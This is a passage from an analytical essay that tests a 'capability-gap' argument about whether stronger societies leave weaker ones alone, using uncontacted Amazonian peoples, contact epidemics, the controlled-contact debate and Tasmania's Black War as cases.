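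FUNAI, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, protected and monitored the Tanaru man's territory from at least 2006. It covered 80 square kilometres, more than North Sentinel, and he was its only inhabitant. Ranchers had probably killed for this land, so the case doesn't fit the explanation that states leave people alone only on worthless land. The state could easily have moved him out, but FUNAI respected his wish to be left alone. If FUNAI had acted a few decades earlier, he might have had a family to live with.

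The Brazilian state was enormously far ahead of the Tanaru man and left him in peace, while the local men with guns who killed his people were much closer to his own level. A defender of the capability-gap argument could cite this as support. But a rancher with a rifle is still far ahead of a family with bows, and the state had helped such men get there. During the military dictatorship of 1964 to 1985, it bulldozed highways through the Amazon with little regard for the people living in the way. According to Fiona Watson, Survival International's research director, in *Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* (Grattan, 2025), the roads attracted settlers, and loggers and ranchers followed with gunmen and disease. The state's technology gave ranchers access to peoples they might otherwise never have reached.

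### Many actors on the stronger side

Brazil adopted a no-contact policy in 1987, as LAB's *Survival International Report* recounts. Under such a policy, outsiders may not approach an uncontacted people unless it seeks contact or faces an emergency. FUNAI's field agents had pushed for the change after seeing the effects of forced contact. Three decades later, Bolsonaro's government put an evangelical pastor in charge of the unit for uncontacted peoples, which gave him access to their coordinates. Watson said the aim was to force contact and "save souls". Bolsonaro's successor, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, has increased budgets and patrols, but in 2023 Congress passed a law that removes many of the legal protections for Indigenous land. Of the 124 uncontacted groups in Brazil, 36 live on land with no protected status.

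Mining companies seem to expect more such laws. By early 2022 they had filed over 3,600 requests to mine in Amazonian territories where uncontacted people live, although mining there was illegal. Illegal miners have already invaded the lands of at least 50 uncontacted groups in the Brazilian Amazon.

Drug traffickers threaten more than 30 percent of the groups in the survey, all of them in the Amazon. The traffickers use remote rivers because nobody watches them, and uncontacted peoples live there for the same reason. Francisco Piyãko, of the Ashaninka people, points out that the tractor that opens a road for timber can also clear a runway for a drug plane.

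Peru's state is divided as well. After the Yavari Mirim vote, a committee of Congress condemned the commission's decision in *Rechazo a la desaprobación de la categorización de la Reserva Indígena Yavarí* (Congreso de la República, 2025). But a member of the same Congress has introduced a bill that, according to AIDESEP (2025), would abolish every reserve for isolated peoples in the country. People with little power do much of the guarding. Julio Cusurichi, a former president of FENAMAD, told the Inter-American Court that his federation, the Yine and other neighbouring peoples had kept the checkpoints going for 25 years.

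So it is hard to identify a single advanced actor here. A logging company, a missionary society and a ministry would each put their own values into the removal test, whereas the capability-gap argument assumes that the stronger side has one set of motives and makes one decision. The weaker people are safe from deliberate removal only if the test fails for *everyone* who can reach them, so the average Peruvian's goodwill does little to protect them.

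Suppose that a hundred firms, gangs and individuals could enter a territory in a given year, and that each has a 97 percent chance of staying out. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay out is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5 percent. These numbers are invented, and real intruders don't decide independently. They watch each other, and they all notice when the government closes a guard post. A state can also raise *c*, the cost of harm, for all of them at once by creating a reserve and patrolling it, while a new road lowers *c*.

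A more advanced actor might control its own members better than Brazil and Peru do, since the Amazon is huge and patrols are expensive. But in Arariboia, in north-eastern Brazil, a volunteer force of Guajajara people who share their land with uncontacted Awá has closed 70 of the 72 illegal logging roads it found when it started. Loggers and others have killed six of the volunteers. Because the volunteers closed that many roads with motorcycles and a few drones, the state's failure to do so looks at least partly like a choice.

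### Land, souls and fear

Most of the harm comes from people wanting the land, or what grows on it or lies under it. This also affects what they are willing to believe. In 2007 Alan García, then president of Peru, said that environmentalists opposed to oil drilling had invented the uncontacted Amazonian. Peruvian officials denied for years that the isolated groups of Yavari Mirim existed, and recognised them only in 2018, according to Mongabay's *Isolated tribes under threat as Peru votes down Yavari Mirim Indigenous reserve* (2025). The groups number an estimated 640 people. By denying that a people exists, officials avoid having to weigh its survival against the oil. Here officials failed to look because they had plans for the land, whereas the capability-gap argument assumes that an actor who doesn't bother to assess a weaker group will leave it alone.

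Missionaries have a different motive, and they target more than one in six of the groups in the survey. In 1967 American missionaries reached the Juma of Brazil and began clearing land for an airstrip. Three years earlier, gunmen sent by local colonists had killed at least 60 Juma, and the handful of survivors had fled deeper into the forest. Mandeí Juma, whose father survived the massacre, says the missionaries brought disease that killed more of her people, including her sister.

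The gunmen wanted the Juma gone, while the missionaries presumably wanted them to live and become Christians. Brazilian officials, who forced contact on isolated peoples well into the 1980s, also often believed they were helping, because they thought these peoples needed to join the national society. The Juma needed outsiders to respect their wish to be left alone, as Yuli_Ban credited India with doing on North Sentinel.

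The capability gap between two societies is a poor guide to who is in danger when a few of their members meet. The Mashco Piro can't threaten the Peruvian state, but they can kill a logger with an arrow, so there is also fear at the frontier. For the logger, *L* is his life and *p* is well above zero. In 2020, in Brazil's Uru Eu Wau Wau territory, an arrow killed Rieli Franciscato, a government expert who had worked to protect Indigenous lands. The people who shot him probably took him for one of the ranchers or loggers who were burning their forest.

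Loggers who expect to be attacked with arrows have a reason to carry guns and shoot first, so their fear probably adds to the killing. But fear rarely starts the conflict, because the loggers come for timber and would be safe if they went home.

The Yine live beside the Mashco Piro, so they can't get away from them by going home. They have much more to fear from the Mashco Piro than anyone in Lima does, and relations are occasionally tense. When the Yine hear the Mashco Piro coming, they hide in their houses. They also plant gardens of plantains, bananas and cassava at the edge of their villages for the Mashco Piro to take.

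## Epidemics after contact, and the dispute over leaving people alone

These gardens let the Yine feed the Mashco Piro without meeting them. This helps protect the Yine from arrows, and it probably protects the Mashco Piro even more, because a friendly visit can kill people who have never had measles or influenza.

In about 1962 a cattle rancher called Gilberto Fernández persuaded many of the Hitnü, hunter-gatherers in the forests of eastern Colombia, to come and live beside him. Amaya-Castellanos, Lobo-Guerrero and colleagues (2025) reconstructed what happened next in *Epidemia (romé) de sarampión entre los Hitnü (Arauca, Colombia, 1964)*, using the diaries of an ethnographer who knew the survivors and conversations with older Hitnü in 2023 and 2024. Fernández gave up part of his ranch for a village, and built houses and a ball court. Other settlers in the region had been hunting Indigenous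 people, so the Hitnü had good reason to prefer him. About 300 people who had lived in scattered camps moved in. In 1964 measles killed at least 100 of them, and one survivor later said this was why there were no old people left. The survivors burned the village and went back to the forest, though today's Hitnü chief still describes Fernández as a good man.

About a third of the Hitnü died, although by these accounts Fernández neither feared them nor wanted anything they had. In the removal test, *V* was high and *R* was close to zero, so he had no reason to get rid of them.

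### Why a friendly visit can kill

To persist, measles needs a steady supply of people who haven't had it. In 1957 the statistician Maurice Bartlett compared measles records from 19 towns in England and Wales. In cities of more than about 250,000 people, measles never went away, because new babies kept arriving. In smaller towns it disappeared between outbreaks. Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015), in *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, use his findings to explain how measles behaves in the Amazon. Among a few hundred people, it infects nearly everyone, runs out of hosts and dies out until a visitor brings it back.

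People who survive measles are normally immune for life, but their children don't inherit the immunity. If the next outbreak comes seventy years later, almost nobody is protected. So a people can be in great danger even if their great-grandparents had plenty of contact with outsiders.

When measles reaches a forest camp, the hunters, mothers and grandparents can all fall ill in the same week, leaving nobody to bring in food and water or look after the babies. In a city, most adults had measles as children or were vaccinated, so only a few people are ill at once and the rest keep working. *An Unusual and Fast Disappearing Opportunity* (Dent and Santos, 2017) describes the usual course of these epidemics as widespread illness, a collapse in food production, and then hunger and many deaths. Some of the dead would probably have survived the infection if someone had been well enough to nurse them.

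Friendly contact can make this worse. People run from raiders, who soon leave, but friendly visitors stay, share food and may gather scattered families in one place, as Fernández did. In the Upper Xingu region of Brazil, the Villas-Bôas brothers (explorers who defended Indigenous rights) and others made peaceful contact with many peoples in a short time, and several groups came to live closer together inside a protected park. Influenza struck ten societies there in 1948, and measles struck in 1954 and 1965. These are the only clear cases Walker and colleagues found of an epidemic spreading from one people to another, though they note that researchers watched the Upper Xingu unusually closely.

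Visitors carry measles because they come from a population large enough to keep it circulating, not because their technology is advanced. But societies with far more advanced technology often do have larger populations. They also often have medicine that could limit the damage if someone brings it and stays to use it.

### Genes or circumstances

Researchers disagree about why these epidemics have killed so many people. One explanation is genetic. The ancestors of Indigenous South Americans reached the continent through a long series of small founding groups, and lost some genetic variety each time. Variety in immune genes helps people fight off more kinds of infection. A virus that does well in one person may also do well in the next if their immune systems are alike. Unlike the small societies of the Amazon, Old World populations also lived with crowd diseases for thousands of years, so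 natural selection had time to favour people with resistance.

The rival explanation attributes the deaths to circumstances, mainly that nobody caught these diseases in childhood. Hunger, crowding, violence and social chaos make the epidemics worse. People with ordinary immune systems would die in large numbers under such conditions.

Vaccines, food and nursing should prevent most deaths after contact if circumstances are the main cause, but even careful contact will be deadly if the main cause is genetic.

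The evidence leans towards circumstances. In 1966 a team led by the virologist Francis Black gave a vaccine made from live, weakened measles virus to the Tiriyó, on the border between Brazil and Suriname, and spent a week recording the temperatures and symptoms of 110 people. Scientists were then debating whether Indigenous immune systems could contain even the weakened virus. Black's team found "no serious impediment to their immunization" (quoted by Dent and Santos). The vaccine was an easier test than measles itself, and Black later argued that genetic similarity had made epidemics in the Americas worse.

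But researchers have struggled to show how any particular genetic difference raises the death rate. Walker and colleagues mention one suggestive case, a link between tuberculosis and immune-gene variants common among the Ache of Paraguay. They also found that death rates had fallen within decades, much faster than genes could change. This suggests that most of the deaths were preventable, though genes may still have contributed.

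### What 117 epidemics show

To measure that fall, Walker and colleagues searched ethnographies and news reports for outbreaks among the Indigenous peoples of Greater Amazonia. They found 117 epidemics between 1875 and 2008, which killed more than 11,000 people in 59 societies. The median outbreak killed 18 percent of the population within a year, or 32 people out of 180. The mean was 25 percent, with a range from under 1 percent to 97 percent. Measles, influenza and malaria made up three-quarters of the total.

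Epidemics became less deadly as time passed after a people's first lasting peaceful contact. They also became less deadly over the calendar years, whenever that contact had happened. In the statistical model, a contact in 1963 led to an annual death rate of 24 percent, and each later year lowers the expected rate by about 1.6 percent of its value. For a contact in 2015, 52 years later, this gives

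**24% × e^(−0.016 × 52) ≈ 10%**

A death rate of 10 percent is still terrible. It would mean 100,000 deaths in a year in a city of a million, and these peoples faced another epidemic after about seven years on average.

The prediction also relies on little recent data. The latest first contact in the sample was in 1987, so the figure for 2015 extends the trend 28 years beyond that date. Only four of the epidemics came after 2000. All four killed less than 5 percent of the population, but two were hepatitis, which rarely kills. Calendar year alone accounts for about a fifth of the variation in death rates, so a particular people could fare much better or worse than the model predicts.

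The sample also has gaps that bias it in both directions. If a whole people died without witnesses, nobody recorded it. Missionary contacts with the Zuruahã, Zo'é and Ayoreo killed many people, but Walker and colleagues left them out because they were too poorly documented. But a contact that caused no epidemic wouldn't appear in a list of epidemics, which makes contact look worse than it was.

Survival International puts the toll much higher, saying disease typically kills more than 80 percent of newly contacted peoples in the Brazilian Amazon. The two figures may measure different things, since six successive epidemics that each killed 25 percent would leave only 18 percent of a population alive if there were no births. Later epidemics, however, were usually milder than the first.

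### Carers who stayed and carers who left

The anthropologist Kim Hill, one of the three researchers behind the 2015 study, reached groups of Ache and Yora within weeks of their first peaceful contact, and the study includes what he learned about who survived. Foreign missionaries looked after the Yora of Peru very well for up to six months, then went on leave, and dozens of Yora died within a few weeks. Something similar had happened in 1975 at an Ache community in Paraguay, where many people died when the Catholic missionaries who had cared for them for a year took a holiday.

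Other Ache groups did far better. After outsiders contacted a band of 25 Northern Ache in 1978, missionaries and anthropologists brought food to the sick and injected antibiotics when infections turned into pneumonia. One person died. A missionary family who met the Puerto Barra Ache in 1979 stayed permanently, and none of the 35 Ache there died from the contact.

These groups are few and small, and Hill favours planned contact, so zero deaths in 35 is not a reliable forecast. But the timing of the deaths strongly suggests that medicine and food made the difference. When the missionaries went on leave, the Yora's genes stayed the same and the missionaries presumably cared about them just as much, but nobody was there to provide either. Hill concludes that a contact team has to be ready to treat people around the clock at first and to stay for years, perhaps decades.

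### How Brazil stopped seeking contact

For much of the twentieth century, Brazilian governments sent missions to make contact, often to clear the way for roads and settlers, and rarely provided care on anything like that scale. Officials made health measures part of their work after contact only once the policy changed in 1987. Survival International's *A Dangerous Controversy* attributes the change to the deaths these missions had caused. In a 2016 letter quoted by the journalist Jo Griffin, FUNAI specialists wrote that the practices of the 1970s and 1980s led to "widespread disintegration and population loss".

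According to *Brasil tem 115 registros de povos indígenas isolados* (Oliveira, 2026), FUNAI's current policy is to run no aid projects among isolated peoples. The agency monitors their land by satellite, sends expeditions to look for traces without meeting anyone, restricts access and sets up health barriers. It also keeps contingency plans in case a group approaches. FUNAI says it wants these peoples to be able to remain isolated if they choose.

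Brazil has made exceptions for a few tiny groups and tried to contact them, including a band of Kawahiva in Mato Grosso and the Tanaru man, who refused contact. The dispute is about how often a group's situation is bad enough to justify such an attempt.

### The case for controlled contact

In *Protecting isolated tribes*, a June editorial in the journal Science, Walker and Hill (2015) called for governments to replace their policy of leaving isolated peoples alone with controlled contact. According to a critical article by Amazon Watch, they asked for "a well-organized plan" and a team of translators and health workers who would stay on site. They also argued that a government that refuses well-planned contacts is failing in its responsibility to these peoples.

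They followed this with *Are Isolated Indigenous Populations Headed toward Extinction?* (Walker, Kesler and Hill, 2016), which used satellite images to track the gardens and villages of eight isolated groups for 10 to 14 years. From earlier work, they estimated about nine people per cleared hectare. One group, near the Brazil-Peru border, had around 50 hectares and perhaps 400 people, and was growing. The other seven had between 2.6 and 13.3 hectares each, which suggests fewer than 120 people in each group. One of the seven, in Ecuador, was clearing slightly more land each year but remained tiny. The other six showed no clear trend.

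Their advice depends on whether a group is growing. If it is, governments should leave it isolated and keep monitoring it from a distance. If it isn't, governments should make contact, provided they can do it well. If they can't, they should improve the group's protection and prepare a better plan.

However, gardens seen by satellite are an imperfect measure of population. A frightened group may give up gardening and move around the forest, so the images would show a decline even if the people survived. The method also can't count nomadic hunter-gatherers such as the Mashco Piro. A population that stays the same size for a decade is not necessarily dying out, although a very small one can disappear after a single bad year.

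Small size also makes contact risky. Walker and colleagues think a people has reasonable long-term prospects after contact if its population doesn't fall below 30 to 50. At a density of nine people per hectare, several of the groups they studied were already in or near that range. A group of 34 that lost 10 percent of its members would have about 31 left.

Their strongest argument is that many of these groups are not really being left alone, because loggers, miners and drug traffickers are already in their forests. In twentieth-century Brazil, Indigenous populations fell by more than 80 percent on average before lasting peaceful contact began, while encounters were still occasional and often hostile. That is about the same as the loss Survival International attributes to disease after contact, but it happened when no official team was there to help.

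In June 2014, about 40 Txapanawa initiated contact with outsiders. They had moved from Peru into Brazil, probably to escape drug traffickers, and their gardens had been shrinking since 2008. The Brazilian government said this was the first contact without deaths, although early reports mentioned respiratory infections. In northern Brazil, a lone Yanomami village in the study was empty by late 2014, and gold miners were known to be nearby. The researchers did not know where the villagers had gone.

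### Consent, care and what comes afterwards

Indigenous organisations, FUNAI specialists and Survival International rejected the proposal. In a letter in Survival International's *Uncontacted Peoples*, South American Indigenous organisations called the proposal "dangerous and illegal" and said isolated peoples have the right to decide whether to make contact. Eighteen experts signed the FUNAI letter in 2016, according to TIME. Brazzil's *Brazil Scolds American Scientists for Calling for Forced Contact with Amazon Indians* reports that they called controlled contact a severe violation of this right.

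Walker and colleagues say that if people refuse peaceful contact, governments should protect their land better instead. The critics often describe this proposal as forced contact, which isn't quite fair. But asking people face to face means approaching them, which could infect them with a disease such as influenza before they have a chance to refuse.

Walker and colleagues also doubt that isolation is much of a free choice. They say everyone they interviewed after contact agreed that isolated people want steel tools and new ideas, but stay isolated mostly because they fear slavery and extermination. The anthropologist Glenn Shepard, whom Oliveira quotes, also describes isolation as self-defence. But interviews after contact leave out the people who died and those who still refuse contact, and they don't seem to represent every survivor. Wamaxuá Awá, who used to live in the forest in Brazil,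 told Survival International that if he met uncontacted Awá he would say, "There's nothing in the outside for you!"

The Indigenous organisations argue that isolated peoples may be right to be afraid, because outsiders still enslave, attack and evict Indigenous people. Better information about the outside world therefore wouldn't necessarily persuade them to join it.

The two sides disagree less about medicine than the tone of their dispute suggests. Survival International says that outsiders' attempts at contact are "always fatal", which is too strong, since nobody died from the contact at Puerto Barra. But the FUNAI experts warn that "there is never absolute control in contact situations", even when a team has everything it needs. In 2015, Walker and colleagues themselves described health care in many remote areas as underfunded and meagre. A state that struggles to keep nurses in villages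 it has known for decades may also struggle to keep them in a newly contacted village.

As an invented example, suppose an unplanned contact would kill half of a people, roughly as the loggers' contact with the Murunahua did, and a planned one would kill 10 percent. Planned contact kills fewer people on average if the chance of an unplanned contact is above 20 percent. That threshold falls to 4 percent if doctors stay and keep the planned toll to 2 percent, and rises to 60 percent if they leave early and the toll is 30 percent. This calculation ignores consent and treats the chance of an unplanned contact as fixed, though guards on the rivers and roads could lower it.

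The critics also worry about the land. In a letter to Science, *Isolated tribes* (2015), they warned that oil companies, loggers and governments that want access to these forests would take over any programme of contact. Walker and colleagues think contact makes it easier to defend a people's rights, and say governments should secure its land immediately. The Hitnü's history partly supports both views. Their population has recovered from the measles epidemic and was about 650 in late 2024. But settlers took much of their forest, and violence has driven some of them into the city of Arauca.

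If promises of land and care are unreliable, the critics are right to put protecting the land first, because that helps whether or not contact ever happens. Protecting the land is a weaker answer for a group whose forest is already full of loggers. If the government neither removes the loggers nor offers help, the group has to face them without support.

Three Awá, the sisters Amakaria and Jakarewyj and Jakarewyj's son Irahoa, were in this position in the Brazilian state of Maranhão. Oropeza (2026), in *Quem são os awá, grupo indígena isolado que fez contato*, reports that they had lived in isolation for years until loggers closed in. They caught influenza and tuberculosis in the forest and became too weak to hunt, and there was nobody else to find food. Awá from a settled community told the three to come with them or the loggers would kill them, and they went. They had become ill and lost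 their home even though no official had forced contact on them.

### The Awá at Tawari, November 2026

On 16 November 2026, about 20 isolated Awá approached a government post near Tawari, a Guajajara village in the Arariboia territory, also in Maranhão. They apparently asked for yams and carried them back into the forest, according to ABC News' *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety* (2026). Viana's *Indígenas Awá-Guajá fazem novo contato e são registrados em vídeo no Maranhão* (2026) reports that a group of about 15, including children, appeared three days later.

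The government had set up a crisis room by the next day, according to The Brazilian Report's *Isolated Awá leave the forest, testing Brazil's no-contact policy* (2026). Imirante's *Equipes de saúde iniciam quarentena após aproximação de indígenas Awá-Guajá no Maranhão* (2026) reports that health teams began a quarantine and that the health ministry and FUNAI put up a sanitary barrier. By 20 November, ten health workers were monitoring the territory. The Ministry of Indigenous Peoples said it still had a policy of not encouraging contact, and that a brief meeting did not mean the Awá had given up their isolation.

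This was a much better response than the Hitnü got in 1964. Officials knew that a shared meal could start an epidemic, and had staff whose job was to prevent one. But such a response still depends on health workers staying long enough to notice if somebody falls ill after going home, which is difficult because the workers are not supposed to enter the forest where that person lives.

It isn't clear why the Awá came. Jornal de Brasília's *Indígenas isolados entram em contato com moradores no Maranhão e geram preocupação* (2026) reports alarm at how thin the children and old people looked. Sarah Shenker of Survival International called the encounter a wake-up call and urged the government to keep intruders out of the forest. If the Awá were hungry because intruders had driven away the game, leaving them alone had not protected them, and Brazil owed them help well before they had to ask for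 yams. But they may have been healthy and simply wanted yams.

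## Tasmania, 1803 to 1847: a weaker people treated as a threat

Twenty people asking for yams don't frighten Brazil's government, but in the 1820s a British colonial government treated a similarly outmatched people as a dangerous enemy. It governed Tasmania, a large island south of mainland Australia that the British then called Van Diemen's Land. Settlers and Aboriginal Tasmanians fought a guerrilla war now known as the Black War, and by 1835 almost all the Aboriginal survivors were in exile on a smaller island. Britain had the most powerful navy in the world, so if a wide capability gap frees the strong from worrying about the weak, its officials should not have been worried.

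### How the fighting began

When the first 49 colonists arrived in 1803, Aboriginal people had lived in Tasmania for more than 30,000 years. Nobody knows how many there were, but *Frontier Conflict in Van Diemen's Land* (Clements 2013), a doctoral thesis that lists all known violence by either side, puts the number at about 3,500. The historian Lyndall Ryan estimates 7,000, while Keith Windschuttle, who defends the colonists, says fewer than 2,000. The estimates differ partly because people lived in bands of 30 to 80, and some bands had probably disappeared before any European listed them.

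Tasmania had fewer than 2,000 colonists in 1815, 12,313 by 1824 and about 24,000 by 1830. Meanwhile the Aboriginal population was shrinking, probably in part because venereal disease had made many people infertile. Clements estimates that about 1,000 Aboriginal people were left in 1824 in the eastern half of the island, where most of the fighting took place. By 1830 white men there outnumbered Aboriginal people by almost 100 to one.

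Violence was sporadic for the first 20 years, although colonists fired on an Aboriginal hunting party within months of landing and killed between three and 50 people, depending on the witness. The number of sheep in the colony then grew from 38,000 in 1814 to 680,000 by 1830, and they spread across the land where Aboriginal people hunted kangaroo. The men who came with the sheep made it dangerous to hunt in the open. The sheep themselves kept nobody out because, as Clements points out, there were hardly any fences. Recorded attacks on colonists rose from three in 1823 to 18 in 1824 and about 250 in 1830.

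Men on the frontier also abducted and raped Aboriginal women. Male colonists outnumbered female colonists six to one in 1822, and Clements considers the resulting demand for Aboriginal women the most important immediate trigger of the war. Like the slavers of the Amazon rubber boom, these men wanted the people themselves, so the removal test covers their violence only if we count the victims among the resources in *R*.

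### The Black War and the Black Line

Britain's naval power did little to protect a shepherd alone in the bush. Aboriginal war parties, usually 10 to 20 men with spears and clubs, attacked huts by day. Colonists attacked camps by night, when the fires showed where people were sleeping. A musket took about half a minute to reload and sometimes failed to fire, so Aboriginal fighters learned to draw a shot and then rush in.

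Both sides killed women and children. In October 1828 Aboriginal attackers fatally wounded Patrick Gough's wife and four-year-old daughter at their home, and the next year others burned his house down. The colonists' reprisals could kill many more people. By Ryan's account, they killed at least 80 members of one clan in June 1827 after the deaths of three stockmen. Clements found no evidence that the colonists ever tried to separate the innocent from the guilty.

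George Arthur, who became governor in 1824, at first threatened to prosecute anyone who murdered Aboriginal people. In April 1828 he banned Aboriginal people from the settled districts unless they carried a government pass, which they had no way of knowing about or getting. On 1 November he declared martial law, which allowed soldiers to shoot those who resisted arrest. The order also said that "defenceless women and children be invariably spared". But Clements found no case in which the government punished a colonist for killing an Aboriginal person, so in practice the penalty that might have added to *V* was close to zero.

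By February 1830 Arthur was offering £5 for each captured adult and £2 for each child. That month the editor of a local newspaper wrote that "extermination seems to be the only remedy", according to So That We Remember's *February Twentysix*. In September Arthur called on the whole community to join a drive, later known as the Black Line, against the remaining bands.

About 2,200 men set out on 7 October. Clements calculated from official registers that roughly 550 were soldiers, 440 free civilians and 1,200 convicts, most of whom had no choice. They were to sweep south-east and push the Aboriginal people onto a peninsula that Arthur planned to make a reserve. The front was over 200 miles long at first, or about one man every 160 yards, in rough country with bad maps. The lines later drew closer together, but people still slipped through. By the time Arthur called off the operation on 26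 November, the colonists had captured two people and killed two. Over the same period, Aboriginal bands had carried out at least 50 attacks, some of them behind the line.

### Surrender and exile

George Augustus Robinson, a Hobart builder, did much better by talking. He travelled with Aboriginal negotiators, including Truganini, a woman from Bruny Island who had seen colonists murder members of her community. On 31 December 1831 they reached the main group still fighting in the east and persuaded its 26 members to surrender. When the group walked into Hobart a week later, its small size shocked the colonists. After the Black Line, they had believed that at least 500 hostile Aboriginal people were still at large, when the real number was probably about 100.

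The colony overestimated the number of Aboriginal Tasmanians by a factor of five. The mistake posed little danger to the colony, but it endangered the Aboriginal Tasmanians, because the colony kept sending armed parties after them when there were very few of them.

Arthur sent the survivors to Flinders Island, off Tasmania's north-east coast. He also authorised Robinson to bring in the peoples of the west, and from late 1832 Robinson was prepared to use force. Many of the western people died of disease in holding stations before reaching Flinders Island.

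About 220 people lived at Wybalenna, the settlement on Flinders Island, in 1833. They could still hunt and hold ceremonies, but they also had to attend Scripture classes and wear European clothes. The exiles now lived close together, as the Hitnü did when measles reached them. By the time Robinson left in 1839, pneumonia, influenza and tuberculosis had killed well over half of those he had brought in. Only 46 people remained when the government closed the settlement in 1847. Wybalenna had a resident doctor, but the care available was plainly inadequate.

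### Counting the dead

Newspapers, inquests and letters recorded most deaths of colonists. Clements counts at least 450 colonists killed or wounded in the east between 1824 and 1831, including 219 dead. Ryan's figure for the whole island up to 1834 is 201 dead.

Aboriginal deaths are much harder to count, because the killers had little to gain by reporting them. Clements found records of 280 killings but thinks most went unrecorded, so he estimates the total by subtraction. About 1,000 Aboriginal people lived in the war zone in 1824 and about 100 survived, so about 900 died. He attributes a third of those deaths to disease, fighting between bands and natural causes, and the remaining 600 to colonists. He says the true figure could be from 400 to 1,000.

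The answer depends heavily on the starting population. Ryan uses 1,200, which would give about 730 killings by the same subtraction. Her own phase-by-phase estimate for the whole island is 878. Windschuttle accepts only 118. His figure is hard to believe, since it could be right only if almost every killing left a record, in places with few police where the only witnesses were usually the killers and their victims.

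So That We Remember's *December Fourteen* calls the war the most evenly matched frontier conflict in Australia's history, because fewer than three Aboriginal people died for each colonist. That seems fair as a comparison of fighting skill. The colonists' losses were also heavy for their population. The Conversation's *Noted works*, a review of Clements's later book, puts their death rate at half that of Australians in the First World War. But the colony gained several thousand people a year, so it could replace its dead, while the war killed more than half of the Aboriginal people in its path.

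### Who was in danger

If the British Empire counts as the strong actor in Tasmania, it was in no danger, because a few hundred people with spears could not sink a British ship or threaten London.

The colony itself was somewhat less secure. It depended on grain, which could be burned, and Clements thinks systematic arson could have seriously threatened its survival in the short term. Aboriginal fighters burned at least three dozen huts and houses, but they never tried to destroy the harvest systematically.

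The danger was real for shepherds and outlying families. Around 80 percent of the victims were labourers, mostly convicts and former convicts, who had to work in exposed places and had no farms of their own to abandon. Landowners were afraid too. One, Lieutenant Torlesse, wrote in 1830 that the fear was "quite paralysing" and asked the government to exchange his land for a grant somewhere safer.

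These people's fear became policy because the government, though not in danger, had to answer to them. In August 1830 Arthur announced that some Aboriginal people had become less hostile, and threatened to punish wanton attacks on them. The settlers of Jericho, a district north of Hobart, petitioned him in "inexpressible alarm". Less than three weeks after his announcement, he called out the Black Line. Arthur had long resisted using force, partly from sympathy and partly because he feared a rebuke from London, but he needed the settlers, who wanted the Aboriginal people gone.

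A state can therefore be almost invulnerable and still treat a weak people as a threat, if it cares about citizens who live within range of that people's spears. In the removal test, *L* includes losses that the actor suffers through others. Loggers in Peru and Brazil who fear arrows could usually go home, but many men on the Tasmanian frontier were convicts serving sentences, and their home was on the other side of the world.

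### Fear or land

Arthur's letters support more than one reading. The House of Commons printed many of them in 1831 as *Copies of all correspondence between Lieutenant-Governor Arthur and His Majesty's Secretary*. In January 1828 he wrote that "all aggression originated with the white inhabitants", and that the colonists should therefore endure a good deal before the government treated Aboriginal people as enemies. He also told London that Aboriginal people complained of losing their country, their hunting grounds and their kangaroo. Yet in the same year, according to the University of Tasmania's *Frontier Conflict*, he wrote that they showed a disposition "systematically to kill and destroy the white inhabitants". By 1830 he was calling them treacherous.

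The historian James Boyce thinks officials built up the record of Aboriginal attacks, which fills 19 volumes, to justify martial law, and that it hid the fact that most Aboriginal people were already dead. Ryan partly agrees. In the University of Newcastle's *Noted works* (2014), she says that most of the Aboriginal victims died before martial law but that more colonists died while it was in force. (Her own counts are 101 colonists before and 90 during, so what rose was the rate rather than the total.)

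An official record can be selective even if the fear in it is genuine. What settlers did is better evidence of their fear than what they told the governor. Some abandoned their farms or refused to live on exposed ones, which we wouldn't expect if fear had been only an excuse for taking land.

But the colonists had created most of the danger they feared. The removal test treats the threat from a weaker group as fixed, but in Tasmania it depended on what the colonists had already done. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group's land is worth 10 to a colony, that the expected loss from leaving the group alone is 1, and that *c* and *V* add up to 20. Removal isn't worthwhile, because 10 plus 1 is less than 20. The colony then settles on half the land without trying to remove the group. The group fights back, and the expected loss rises to 30. The remaining land is worth only 5, but removal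 is now worthwhile, because 5 plus 30 is more than 20. So a colony that would not have destroyed the group for its land does so out of fear, after taking half of that land.

That seems to be roughly what happened in the east. Taking fewer sheep into the hunting grounds could also have reduced the danger, but in January 1828 Arthur instead suggested a reserve in the north-east, with food and clothing for Aboriginal people who stayed inside it. The settlers would keep the rest of the land. Years later he estimated that the Aboriginal threat had doubled the cost of raising sheep.

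Fear explains much less of what happened in the west. According to the University of Tasmania's account, eight tribes lost their land to the Van Diemen's Land Company, a British sheep and cattle business with 250,000 acres in the north-west, although they had taken no part in the Black War. Edward Curr, who was both the company's manager and the local magistrate, encouraged his employees to kill them. Some members of these tribes fought the company's shepherds, but only after shepherds had killed a man and abducted women. The government kept removing western peoples after the main surrender in the east, when the danger to most settlers was over.

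Arthur believed that removal was the only way to save the Aboriginal Tasmanians from the settlers. He may well have been sincere, as Brazilian officials often were when they forced contact on isolated peoples. The obvious alternative was to restrain the settlers, which he had tried to do with proclamations but hardly ever by putting them on trial.

### The word "genocide"

The UN's 1948 convention defines genocide as certain acts committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. Raphael Lemkin, the lawyer who coined the word, regarded Tasmania as a clear case. Ryan once wrote of a "conscious policy of genocide". Most historians who have recently written on the question accept the term.

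Henry Reynolds, who supervised Clements's thesis, disagrees about the government. He cites a letter of November 1830 in which Sir George Murray, the minister responsible for the colonies, warned Arthur that the extinction of the Aboriginal people would leave "an indelible stain" on the British government. Tom Lawson replies that their destruction was the inevitable result of British policies for colonising the island, whatever ministers said they wanted. He describes the attempt to turn the exiles on Flinders Island into Christian farmers as cultural genocide.

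Clements extends Reynolds's defence to the settlers. He argues that they killed mostly out of revenge and self-preservation, without an ideology like the Nazis'. He also argues that genocide happens to helpless minorities rather than to a capable enemy in a war.

However, the convention requires intent, not ideology or helplessness. People can set out to destroy a group because they are afraid of it. The Rwandan genocide, one of Clements's contrasting cases, took place during a civil war against a largely Tutsi rebel army. Clements himself says that by 1830 many frontier colonists seem to have accepted that extermination was necessary. His evidence of fear helps explain why they wanted this, but doesn't disprove that they did. The case against the government is harder to settle, because Arthur gave orders to spare people while the government pursued policies that predictably destroyed them.

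### Survivors, and H. G. Wells's Martians

Aboriginal Tasmanians survive today. Many descend from Aboriginal women, some of whom had been abducted, who lived with sealers on the islands of Bass Strait, between Tasmania and the mainland. When Truganini died in 1876, many people wrongly called her the last Aboriginal Tasmanian, and the mistake lasted well into the twentieth century.

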